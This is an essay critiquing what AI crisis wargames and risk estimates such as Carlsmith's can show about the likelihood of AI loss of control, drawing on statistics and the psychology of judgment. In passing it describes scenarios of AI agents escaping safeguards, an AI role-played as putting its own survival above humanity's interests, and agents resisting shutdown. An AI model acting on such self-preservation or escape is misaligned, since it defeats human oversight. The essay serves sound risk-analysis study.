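If each of a story's six steps has a 70 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 12 percent chance (0.7^6). Adding a detail with a 10 percent chance, such as the first attack hitting Los Angeles, lowers that to about 1.2 percent. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted on the blog Farnam Street.

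The arithmetic is right, but it is easy to use the wrong probabilities. An agent that has got past a company's safeguards is probably very capable, so it is more likely to succeed at the later steps too. If the first step has a 70 percent chance and each of the others has 90 percent given the ones before, the whole story has a 41 percent chance. Dividing a story into more steps can also make almost any story look improbable. If someone splits each of the six steps in two and gives all twelve 70 percent, the result is 1.4 percent, but each would need about 84 percent to be consistent with the original six.

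Joseph Carlsmith, at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, made a real estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070 and destroy most of the value its future could have had, an outcome much worse than anything in Robot Insurgency. He gave six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each conditional on the ones before, which multiply to about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

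Carlsmith's premises are much broader than the steps of a scenario. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Many different scenarios would satisfy this premise, because it doesn't specify a company, a method of escape or a first target. A reader who is now certain of it, and keeps Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five premises, gets an overall probability of about 8 percent.

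Carlsmith says his numbers should be "held very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also warns that people may not properly imagine what else would be true if the earlier premises were true. As a check, he condensed the argument into three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he doubts that this does much to remove bias.

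Other philosophers dispute the reasoning behind such estimates. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of this claim, and that the leading defences of the claim don't establish that version. Someone who agrees with him would probably assign lower probabilities to several of Carlsmith's premises than Carlsmith does. Playing a scenario couldn't settle this disagreement if its designers had already decided that the AI would seek power.

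### Many paths to the same end

Suppose there are 20 paths to loss of control, and each has only a 2 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that the world avoids all of them is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance that at least one happens. If no two of them can happen together, the chance of at least one is 40 percent.

But the paths may have a step in common. If all 20 need an agent that can resist being shut down, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone builds one, their combined probability can't be more than 10 percent. Adding up their probabilities as if the paths were unrelated would exaggerate the risk. Giving every path on a long list a modest-sounding 5 percent can also exaggerate it.

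People can therefore misuse a game in two opposite ways. Someone who has just played Robot Insurgency may treat its story as the whole risk. She may then overestimate how probable the danger is and spend her entire budget on defending power stations against rogue agents, even though AI systems could escape human control without attacking one. Someone else may notice how many things had to go wrong in the story and conclude that we are safe. His reasoning shows only that this path is improbable, and the other 19 may matter more.

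Carlsmith avoids the second mistake by treating his 5 percent as a lower bound, since AI could cause the catastrophe even if one or more of his six premises were false. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises.

### Whose estimate should go up?

Showing that a disaster is possible can raise someone's estimate of its probability, but whether it does depends on what they believed before. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a case from Los Angeles, in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into it carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Telling him about the snake would have greatly raised his estimate of the risk, but it would not have changed the estimate of a neighbour who had seen it go in.

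For a path to loss of control, the calculation is

probability of the path = chance that the path is open × chance that it happens if it is open

Suppose three engineers agree that an escape route, if it is open, has a 5 percent chance of leading to loss of control. The first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is open, the second 50 percent and the third 95 percent. They therefore estimate the probability of losing control through this route at 0.5, 2.5 and 4.75 percent. Then players find the route in a game, and a technical check confirms that it is open in the company's systems. All three engineers should now estimate 5 percent. The first engineer's estimate has gone up tenfold and the second's has doubled, but the third's has hardly changed.

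The most that a proof of possibility can do, then, is to divide someone's estimate by the chance she already gave to the path being open. Without the technical check it does less, because the route may exist only in the game. And it gives the engineers no reason to change the 5 percent they agreed on. (An engineer who had given the path a probability of exactly zero could not use Bayes' rule at all, since zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. She would have to admit that her starting point was wrong and make a new estimate.)

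A game may change the probability an official gives to one path without changing her estimate of the total risk. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of a well-known reactor safety study who worried about accidents nobody had thought of. They respond by adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability too. Suppose the official gives two known paths 1 percent each and "other" 3 percent, for a total of 5 percent. A game then shows her a third path, which she also puts at 1 percent. If this is the sort of thing she had in mind for "other", she should move 1 point from that category to the new path, and her total stays at 5 percent. A colleague who listed the same two paths but left nothing for "other" should raise the total from 2 percent to 3 percent.

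The official might also decide that 3 percent was too little for "other", especially if she had never considered the new path and the players found it within minutes. Kaplan and Garrick point out that there is always some evidence about this category, because nothing in it has happened in our experience so far. That is more reassuring about a type of power station that has run for decades than about AI agents that companies have only just begun deploying.

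## What counting outcomes over many runs measures

A single run of an AI crisis game can end in disaster because of one unlucky roll or one reckless player. That explanation is much less plausible if 30 of 40 runs end in loss of control. The 75 percent rate is an estimate of how often this game ends that way when similar people play it. More runs would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show how likely loss of control is in the real world.

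The share of runs that end badly depends on the starting situation, the rules, the facilitator's rulings, the players and luck. Repeating the game averages out the luck and, if the organizers recruit different people each time, some of the differences between players. It doesn't average out the effect of the rules, because they are the same in every run.

Intelligence Rising is a good case because its designers have published an unusually candid account of how it works. The game has five versions for different audiences, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge (*Intelligence Rising*). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 under largely stable rules. It excludes games that used a policy mechanism the designers introduced in 2023.

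### How a game of Intelligence Rising ends

Four teams play, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn represents two years. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which inventions depend on which others. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using his judgment, dice, and each team's scores for budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power.

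"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the tree, which the designers define as AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the final turn, and each rolls separately. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone. A roll is usually necessary even when the teams have agreed to slow down until they are confident of safety and nobody has tried to cheat.

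Suppose, as an invented example, that each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe. If one team deploys, 30 percent of games end badly. If three teams deploy, all three rolls must succeed, which has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, chance of happening, so about 66 percent of games end badly. Other odds give other results:

| Chance that each system is safe | Bad endings if one team deploys | If two deploy | If three deploy |
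|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 70% | 30% | 51% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

The designers and the facilitator choose the row, and the players influence the column. If an organizer reported that 66 percent of games ended in catastrophe, a reader would need to know the odds on the dice to learn anything from the number. It would be more informative to report that three teams deployed at once, because that depends partly on how the players competed. The facilitator can also affect how many teams deploy, by announcing an independent discovery that lets a second team catch up.

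The rules for combining rolls are also assumptions about the world. Rolling separately for each company assumes that the safety of one company's system is unrelated to the safety of another's, but companies that use similar methods might all succeed or all fail. If a single roll determined whether all three systems were safe, the share of bad endings in the example would be 30 percent however many teams deployed. The rule that one unsafe system ruins everything assumes that the safe ones could not contain it. A designer could defend both rules, for example by arguing that an AI this powerful would do irreversible harm before anyone could respond, but watching another hundred games would give someone who disagreed no reason to change her mind.

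### Rules that reappear as findings

The game's rules also partly explain other patterns in the study, such as governments reacting to problems with AI rather than anticipating them. The designers say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments, unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. Government teams could have done either but mostly didn't, so the pattern partly reflects their choices. But the same players would have looked better prepared in a game with slower companies.

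The facilitators report that complete nationalization of AI companies is more common in China than in the United States in their games. When the US team tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator requires extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. These checks may be realistic, but they also make American nationalization fail more often, and players who know about them may not try it.

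The speed of AI progress affects almost everything in the game. The designers made it faster than their own median estimates to get participants to think progress might be faster than they had expected. This also let world politics stay familiar throughout the game. They say the faster pace later proved more accurate than they had expected. This is a good reason to take the pace seriously, but the evidence for it came from watching real AI companies. In the game, a faster pace gives governments fewer turns to act before the most advanced systems arrive, so a count of unprepared governments would partly reflect the designers' choice of speed.

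### Who played and who kept records

The players were far from a random sample of people who might make such decisions. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members are often concerned about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or NGOs, seven university courses, four AI companies and two insurance companies. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

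That makes the players better informed than the public, which probably helps with realism. It may also make them more likely to share the designers' picture of how an AI race would go. If players have read that companies will neglect safety under competitive pressure, they may neglect safety when playing a company because they think the role requires it.

Nationality could have a similar effect. The facilitators find that players acting as the Chinese government tend to prioritize safe AI and portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. But the players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Counting the games in which China behaved responsibly would therefore largely measure how often Western players imagined it doing so.

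Three people who had helped design the game facilitated all 43 games between them. They facilitated 20, 19 and 15 games (some had more than one facilitator). They wrote the study with a fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any. After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill out a form recording the main events and how strongly eleven themes had featured. They did this for 17 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report for the client, but for many the study must rely mainly on memory.

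Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of the forms for that person's own games. The three facilitators then answered the study's questions separately before grouping their answers together, which makes it less likely that one confident person determined the findings. However, they had been exchanging lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent and that they may have pushed the games' stories in particular directions, both as designers and as facilitators.

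Most of the resulting frequencies are words such as "often", "in most games" or "in a few games". One exception is that competition for computer chips was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games. Words are suitable for a study of what experienced facilitators have learned, but turning "often" into 70 percent would be inventing a measurement.

### When dice choose the AI's goals

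The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, has run a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. One player acts as the AI. The AI's goals, which many designers fix in advance, are drawn at random from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

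In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing this role. He rolled dice at the start to find out what his character valued. The character was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. AI abilities grew at the pace of the AI 2027 forecast, and each 30-minute round covered a few months.

Rolling dice for the AI's goals is better than deciding in advance that it is hostile, because the organizers can see what happens with both good and bad goals. But they still have to set the odds. Suppose that AIs with bad goals take over in 80 percent of runs and AIs with good goals in 10 percent. If the dice produce bad goals half the time, the AI takes over in 45 percent of all runs. If they produce bad goals one time in five, it takes over in 24 percent. The organizers could avoid this problem by reporting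 the 80 and 10 percent rates separately. They could then show how much the AI's goals matter in the game without claiming to know how likely bad goals are in the world.

The published summary describes the outcomes only in general terms. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. Cyberattacks happen in every run, and a few runs end in a third world war.

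One participant has described two runs with opposite endings. In the first, the organizers made the US executive branch more competent and more worried about AI than they expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, they made China's government the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and influence, so China had little to offer it in return for a pause. In the first run, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it.

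Someone who helped run the exercise replied that the Chinese side could have been bolder and that he would like to try again to see whether it could win. Most players would have lost from that position if bargaining power decided the ending, but others might have won if the cause was timid play. Two runs cannot show which explanation is right, because the players and the AI's goals could have changed along with the government.

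Averaging the two runs would not show that humans lose half the time. Like the odds on the dice, that figure would depend on the organizers' choices, in this case how many runs of each version to hold. The starting point can also change. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee.

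Any tally also depends on how its compiler groups the endings. Someone who has helped run such exercises recalls one in which every AI was misaligned, but the AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they didn't think they could control them. A count of runs without a runaway AI might group this one with runs in which the AI was safe, though a company would draw very different lessons from the two kinds of run.

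### What it means that something never happened

Organizers often notice that something happened in every run, or in none. There is a simple way to calculate how much this can establish about the game. If an event has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never happens in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing no such event is

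p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an outcome never occurs in four runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its probability per run is about 53 percent. If it never occurs in 43 runs, the limit is about 7 percent. For more than about 20 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

The limit for four runs is surprisingly high. An event that happens in half of all runs of a game would still have a 1 in 16 chance of not happening in any of four runs. In Robot Insurgency, players in all four runs wanted to shut down systems that the attack might have infected. Even if we treat those runs as independent and identical, the result is compatible with up to 53 percent of similar groups not wanting a shutdown.

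A long series of games can also contain few runs of any one scenario. RAND's first 52 runs covered nine scenarios, an average of about six each. If something never happened in six runs of a scenario, the upper limit on its probability is still 39 percent. Adding runs of other scenarios would lower that limit only if the event were about equally likely in all of them.

A 95 percent upper confidence limit means that any higher true rate would have produced a count as low as the one observed less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. To calculate that probability with Bayes' rule, an analyst must also state how likely she thought each possible rate was before the runs. Both the limit and the probability apply only to the rate in the game.

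### The teams that never waited

The most striking result of this kind in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* is that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team this choice. (Some players did pause development at an earlier stage, so the result is only about the last step.)

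With 43 independent games, the upper limit on how often a game would include such a delay is about 7 percent. The real number of opportunities is uncertain, because the facilitators did not offer the choice in every game, which lowers it, and some games had several deploying teams, which might raise it. Counting only the 17 games with record forms gives a limit of about 16 percent. That is probably too cautious, because a team that stopped at the last moment would have been memorable. Facilitators probably remember this more reliably than how often teams spied on each other.

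Dependence between the games is a bigger problem. Suppose one facilitator describes the option to delay in a way that makes it sound foolish. All of his groups may then reject it for the same reason, and counting each of them as separate evidence exaggerates how much we know. Statisticians often handle such clusters by replacing the number of runs with a smaller effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

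Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs in each cluster, and r is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. Suppose, for simplicity, that each facilitator ran a third of the 43 games alone, and the correlation was 0.2. The 43 games would then provide about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 7 percent to about 23 percent. Nobody can estimate the correlation from this result alone, because every game came out the same way. The formula doesn't account for influences that all three facilitators shared, such as the rules.

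A limit of 7 or even 23 percent would still be a strong result about the game. The facilitators think competition makes teams behave this way. They describe companies cutting corners in the endgame even after spending much of the game telling governments how important safety is. Many of the players already knew about AI safety. If people who worry about unsafe AI deploy it anyway under pressure, people who don't worry might be even less likely to wait.

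There are other explanations, however. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, or more than four hours each, and the decision to deploy often comes on the final turn. A team that waits on that turn may never find out what its system would have done, whereas a real company that waits a year can deploy the following year. The game also has formal victory conditions, and players may just want to see the result of the dice roll. They may also take more risks than a real executive would, because they don't have to live with the consequences after the game ends.

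The result is good evidence that teams in Intelligence Rising rarely wait at the last step. It is weaker evidence that competition would stop a real company from waiting, because the games don't separate the effect of competition from the effect of the final turn. More games under the same rules would reduce the 7 percent further but wouldn't separate the two effects.

### What a controlled comparison adds

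The designers could separate the effect of competition from that of the final turn by changing one and keeping the other the same. Suppose facilitators randomly split 40 teams deciding whether to deploy into two groups of 20. They tell the first group that their nearest rival is far behind and the second that a rival is about to deploy. If 12 teams in the first group delay and only 2 in the second do, the difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 25 to 75 points. The final turn alone can't explain this difference, since both groups face one. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that most of the cautious players ended up in the same group.

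A comparison like this can be credible even when the individual rates are not. Suppose players are bolder than real executives, so that each group delays 20 percentage points less often than real companies would. Both rates are then wrong, but the difference between them is right because the errors cancel. This works only if the error is about the same size in both groups. If the game makes players so bold that nobody delays, both rates will be zero, and the experimenters will find no difference even if having a close rival strongly affects whether real companies delay.

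The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran games of this type in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The games were about nuclear deterrence rather than loss of control. Players represented Green State, which had to protect an ally from Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The experimenters randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government.

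The players did not know that Purple State's moves were scripted. In the first round there was a crisis, in the second Purple State carried out limited strikes on the ally, and in the third it launched widespread conventional attacks on both countries. In each round, players chose responses from a menu and discussed their reasons.

Purple State escalated in every game because the designers had scripted it to, so nobody could use these games to estimate how often a crisis between nuclear powers gets worse. But both groups faced the same script, so the script alone could not explain why they responded differently. Fixing the rival's behaviour therefore made the games better for measuring the effect of information about AI.

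Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Knowing about the rival's AI did not clearly change which combination of diplomacy, economic pressure and force the players chose in the first round, how forceful their choices were, which parts of the rival's military networks they targeted, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The exception was in the third round, when players who did not know about the rival's AI chose stronger conventional attacks, arguing that escalating might end the crisis sooner.

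This is better evidence than a participant's comparison of two very different runs, but it is still weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If information about AI had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 percent threshold by luck would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95^6). One significant result out of six is therefore not very surprising.

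The players also talked to each other. The experimenters put the two groups in separate rooms, each with a facilitator, so one persuasive person could have influenced everyone in a room. A phrase like "escalating to de-escalate" might spread this way. If both exercises used two rooms, the 29 players had only four separate discussions, and for some purposes four is a more relevant sample size than 29.

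Finding no difference is weak evidence too. Suppose information about AI doubled the share of players who chose some response, from 30 to 60 percent. With 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, a standard test would miss this more often than not. CSIS nevertheless concludes that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own" (ML is machine learning), a much stronger claim than its results support. Elsewhere it says, more cautiously, that the study needs more observations, more levels of AI capability and a wider range of players, and that differences in age, gender or professional background might have affected the results.

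### The case for much larger games

More runs and better controls would reduce all of these problems. Dustin League and William Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argue in War on the Rocks for treating some wargames as scientific experiments. In what they call analytic wargames, designers test a stated hypothesis, control the variables, and run the game often enough to tell whether a difference is statistically significant. They write that most self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed fall short. The norm is a small number of runs with uncontrolled variables, which they attribute to limited resources.

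Those limits are severe for games with human players. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a single rule change moves the rate of an outcome from 30 percent to 50 percent, an experimenter needs about 93 runs of each version, or 186 in total. Intelligence Rising was played 43 times in nearly four years, so at that pace the experiment would take about 17 years. With ten players in each game, it would need around 1,900 people.

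Experimenters can reduce the work by asking a narrower question. CSIS had each player make several decisions in a short scripted crisis, so it didn't need a new game for every decision. The designers of Intelligence Rising could similarly write up the final turn as a separate exercise and give it to hundreds of people individually. This would be easy enough to repeat with close and distant rivals. But people who had not spent hours building a company and arguing with its competitors might find it easier to wait, so the exercise would lose some of the pressure the designers wanted to study.

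League and Dawson hope to get more runs by using language models as players, since the models can complete hundreds in hours. They recognize that more runs don't remove bias, because every copy of a model has the same tendencies. They compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise figure that is still too high. They think varying the human players removes some of the players' individual quirks but never all of them.

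The comparison also applies to rules. With three deploying teams and the invented 70 percent chance that each team's system is safe, a thousand games would probably put the share of bad endings within 3 points of 66 percent. If the right chance were 90 percent, the share should have been 27 percent, but nothing in the thousand games would reveal the mistake. Finding it would require evidence about the safety of real AI systems.

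Large experiments are most useful for finding out which parts of a game matter. If the share of bad endings hardly changes when designers double the time available to governments, people can stop arguing about how much time governments would have, at least for this game. If the share falls by half when companies can verify each other's promises, researchers have a reason to study verification in the real world. Experimenters can learn this without treating any of these shares as the probability of a real catastrophe.

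## Why readers take a played crisis to be likely

A player in Robot Insurgency can know that the designers scripted the agents' escape and still feel, after two hours of dealing with it, that a real escape has become more likely. Someone who reads a vivid account of the game may feel the same. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied similar changes of mind by asking people to imagine events, judge detailed stories, or go through lists of ways something might happen. Their participants were students, forecasters, doctors and mock jurors rather than players or readers of game reports, so we should be careful applying the results to AI crisis games.

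### Imagining the event

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had learned anything about the voters. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predicted season records did not differ.

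Carroll attributes these results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. For example, someone might estimate the divorce rate in her town by recalling divorced friends. A player who is later asked about loss of control can easily recall the briefing about 26 deaths in Los Angeles, but she has no equally vivid memory of a year in which AI agents did nothing like that.

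In both experiments, some students also had to explain the event they imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. If the same is true of games, a scenario can affect readers' expectations without convincingly explaining how the agents escaped. But Carroll's students were choosing between outcomes that everyone already took seriously. The effect could be larger or smaller for an event that nobody has seen.

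Imagining something can also change what people do. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and those people then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. People who imagined the benefits of cable television were more likely to request a free trial, and eventually to subscribe, than people who received an information packet. In a related 1985 experiment, participants who imagined being in a car accident agreed more with traffic safety proposals when a supposed consumer group phoned them afterwards.

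The car accident experiment is the closest of these to a crisis game. An official who has spent an afternoon imagining a rogue AI may be more willing to support emergency powers, even if she has learned nothing about how likely a rogue AI is.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely when the imagining is hard. In another experiment, people who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been unassertive then rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall twelve assertive ones. Twelve examples of either are hard to find, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence that they didn't have the trait. If the person playing an AI needs three hours and several failed plans to escape, the other players might conclude that an escape is less likely than they had assumed. Readers of a report that mentions only the plan that worked would not learn how hard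 it was to find.

In the murder cases in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors likewise gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would also match.

It is less clear how much people's sense of risk depends on what they read. Research by Thorsten Pachur found limited evidence for psychologists' long-held view that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as murder, because the news covers them heavily. According to the Technical University of Munich (2024), which describes that view as debunked, deaths among people's own acquaintances affect their sense of risk more than news coverage does. This is a reason to doubt that reading about one game changes many minds. It is less reassuring about loss of control than about murder, though, because nobody has acquaintances who died in an AI takeover,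 and people may have only stories and games to judge by.

### Adding a cause

In July 1982, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The first group's average was 0.14 percent and the second group's was 0.47 percent, even though a story can't be more probable than any of its parts.

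Students made the same mistake about disasters. They put the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 3.1 percent, but the chance of a flood drowning that many anywhere in North America at only 2.2 percent.

The extra detail in these stories supplied a cause. People may find it hard to see why diplomatic relations would break down, and an invasion of Poland gives them a reason. A motive can also supply a cause. When Kahneman and Tversky described a smuggler under police investigation, students ranked it more probable that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all.

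AI crisis games are full of causes and motives. Readers who are told only that a company released an unsafe model may wonder why it would do that. The story becomes easier to believe if they also learn that a rival was about to launch and the board panicked, although it now covers fewer of the ways a company might release an unsafe model.

People probably make this error partly because they understand "probable" to mean something like "makes sense". But Kahneman and Tversky found a similar error without using the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die. About 65 percent of those playing for real money bet on a longer sequence over a shorter one contained within it, even though the shorter one must come up at least as often.

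The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many such errors disappear when experimenters ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to overturn the earlier findings. Kahneman and Tversky's own results partly support Gigerenzer on this point. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65 percent of students wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did. The rate fell to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

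An organizer could use this method after a game by asking players to imagine 100 countries that deploy similar AI agents, then estimate how many lose control of them, how many suffer an attack on their infrastructure, and how many experience both. The last number can't be larger than either of the others, and players are more likely to notice this when they are counting countries. But all three estimates could still be far too high.

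### Listing the possibilities

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the specific ways an event could happen, which they call unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives tends to lower it.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with appendicitis and two other conditions added. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. Those with the long list gave the three added conditions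 and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, a total of 69 percent. They put gastroenteritis at 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

The doctors with the short list may have forgotten some of the other conditions. But in another case, Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect that forgetting can't easily explain. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

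| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 164. When only two outcomes were possible, the estimates added up to 99 percent. One group of medical students put the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital at 78 percent, and another group put his chance of dying there at 21 percent. So people overestimate a possibility when it is spelled out and the alternatives are left vague, not simply because an experimenter asks about it.

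Game reports often describe one path in detail and leave out everything else that could happen. RAND's report on loss of control covers five scenarios. Suppose five officials each read about a different one and give it a 10 percent chance. If no two of the scenarios can happen together, these estimates add up to a 50 percent chance that one of them will happen. Yet any of the officials might have said 15 percent if asked about loss of control in general. A sixth official who read a list of ways such a crisis could fizzle out might say 5 percent.

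Naming specific possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. All of them read the same symptoms and were told that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20 percent wanted the scan. When it also named several brain conditions, 32 percent did. An official choosing between precautions after a game is in a similar position, because the game's designers have decided which dangers to name.

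### "Plausible", "realistic" and other words

Some ordinary English words make it easier to mistake a possible event for a probable one. When a designer calls a scenario "plausible", she may mean only that she can't find a mistake in it, but a reader may think she means it is a fair guess at what will happen. "Credible" and "could" can mislead readers in the same way.

The word "realistic" causes a different problem because it often describes the exercise rather than the scenario. A former official who calls a game realistic may mean that the cabinet meeting was like those he attended, with too little information and too many people talking. That similarity is relevant to how officials would behave in a crisis but not to whether AI agents will cause one. In a news story, though, readers may take his remark as a forecast.

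Intelligence analysts have known about such misunderstandings for decades. In 1951, US analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 percent, though they had all approved the phrase. Readers will probably disagree about the meaning of such a phrase at least as much as its writers did.

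*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by the designers of Intelligence Rising, distinguishes plausibility from likelihood. It describes scenario planning as a way to prepare for futures that are "plausible but not necessarily likely". Later, it discusses a cyberattack as momentous as Nazi Germany seizing the main American nuclear weapons sites in 1944, and calls this "not only very plausible but also, arguably, likely". Readers can see that "likely" is a further claim and can ask what supports it. If the paper had said only "very plausible", many readers would have concluded that such an attack was likely without noticing the inference.

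### What players believe afterwards

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report big changes in players' beliefs, which they had not expected when they started the project. They think the game makes it normal to talk about AI transforming society, a topic that can seem too speculative at work. Players also come to appreciate how uncertain the future of AI is, even if they arrived with fairly confident views. In the early turns they usually worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and by the end they are more concerned about catastrophe.

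The facilitators describe these as impressions from talking to players during and immediately after games. In 2024, they wrote that a separate study would use surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence more rigorously. Their impressions are still useful, because people who have run dozens of games would probably notice if players always left unmoved. But a player who talks about catastrophe in the last turn may just be responding to how dangerous the technology has become in the game. The facilitators also can't know whether a change lasts a month, or whether players now think catastrophe is more likely or have only stopped dismissing it.

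The facilitators also write that running the games has greatly increased their own concern about an AI race, especially about a war that starts because one country fears another's AI. They had often watched the losing side attack in the final turn. Their increased concern could be a reasonable response to evidence, since they saw many informed people independently decide that an attack was justified. But the facilitators had also written the rules that made the final turn so dangerous, and they say that the experience made the uncertainty more "visceral". Even people who know exactly what the designers put into a game may find it hard to tell how much of their concern comes from evidence and how much from the emotional effect of the game.

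### The unfamiliar and the improbable

A game might make people's estimates too high in the ways described so far, but their estimates may also have been too low before they played. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, Schelling warned that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. An event they have never thought seriously about seems strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and see no reason to think about it seriously.

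A game can make people spend an afternoon on something they would otherwise have dismissed. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that players often refuse to believe that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators accept that this may be a sensible view of how markets work, but think it could also come from difficulty imagining anything so unlike the present. They cite the power of the East India Company in the 1700s as a precedent.

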